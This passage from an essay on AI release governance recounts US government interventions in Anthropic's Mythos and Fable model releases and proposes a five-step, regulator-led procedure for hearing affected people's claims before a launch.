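The American government soon took a larger part, though not always on behalf of the people at risk. In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations. It feared misuse, but it also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them without slowing the government's own use. On the second point, at least, the government was acting as a powerful customer protecting its own access. *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint.

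In June Anthropic released a successor in two forms. It describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block dangerous work, and Mythos 5 as the version for a few trusted partners, without some of those safeguards. On 12 June the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some American firms kept access to the earlier model while a European agency lost it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic restored access to Fable worldwide about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls.

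Moving a release decision out of the company doesn't by itself make it fair. Anthropic argued in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through an open process set out in law and based on technical facts. The company has an interest in saying so, but it is right, because an order without reasons gives outsiders no more to examine than an executive's hunch does.

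### A procedure for release decisions

The comparison supports using several of the rules, each for the job it does best:

1. **Set the launch conditions early.** *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) recommends collective agreement, at the start of development, on the measurements and thresholds that would justify deployment. For the photo editor, the threshold might be no more than one abusive image in 20,000 edits, which the 90% filter would just meet. A developer that has published this figure will find it harder to relax when the retailer complains.
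2. **Look for the people affected.** The all-affected principle should trigger the search, and marginalised groups are a good place to begin it. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) proposes an open invitation through which affected people put themselves forward, with interpreters to explain the technology to them and their concerns to the developer. None of them should work for the developer. A victims' charity can speak for people who can't yet know that they will be harmed.
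3. **Admit claims on moral grounds.** A claim counts if there is good moral reason to honour it, including when nobody has made it yet. The claimant's power doesn't count, though the developer may have to plan for what a powerful party will do.
4. **Rank the admitted claims by severity, and then choose the remedy.** For each grave harm, the developer should compare delay with a filter, a smaller launch or compensation, and choose whatever prevents the most harm at a reasonable cost to everyone else.
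5. **Publish the reasons and keep the decision open.** People need to know what the developer decided about their claim and how to challenge it.

The developer can do most of this itself, but it shouldn't have the last word on whether a disputed claim is legitimate. For claims that could block or delay a launch, a public regulator seems the best judge. Courts are impartial but usually slow, and they can apply only existing law. An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to please it. A citizens' jury would be good at questions on which society has no settled view, but its members can't inspect a model without expert help. A regulator could employ the experts, convene a jury when the dispute is about values, and order the developer to hold back the disputed feature while the claim is being decided.

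The events of June show that the law should make such a regulator hear from affected people as well as the company, decide by a fixed date, and publish its reasons, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Either side should also be able to appeal to a court. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) lists safety thresholds for releasing more capable models among the decisions that may call for a democratic process, so elected legislators should set the regulator's general standards.

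Until such a law exists, a developer could bind itself by contract to an independent panel. Anthropic suggested in April that a third-party body might eventually be best placed to run work like Glasswing. In October it let security professionals apply for three levels of access, which at least lets people put themselves forward, but Anthropic still runs the programme. A panel would need the power to overrule the company, and affected groups should help choose its members.

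Kaminski and Malgieri think participation is necessary but not sufficient, and want groups to have a right to contest AI systems already in use. A successful challenge should be able to change a system's design or even stop its use. The photo editor's filter, for example, would still let through 1,000 images a week. One woman who complains may get her picture taken down, but a group of several hundred could show the regulator that the filter keeps failing in the same way, and ask the regulator to suspend edits of real people until the developer has fixed the filter.
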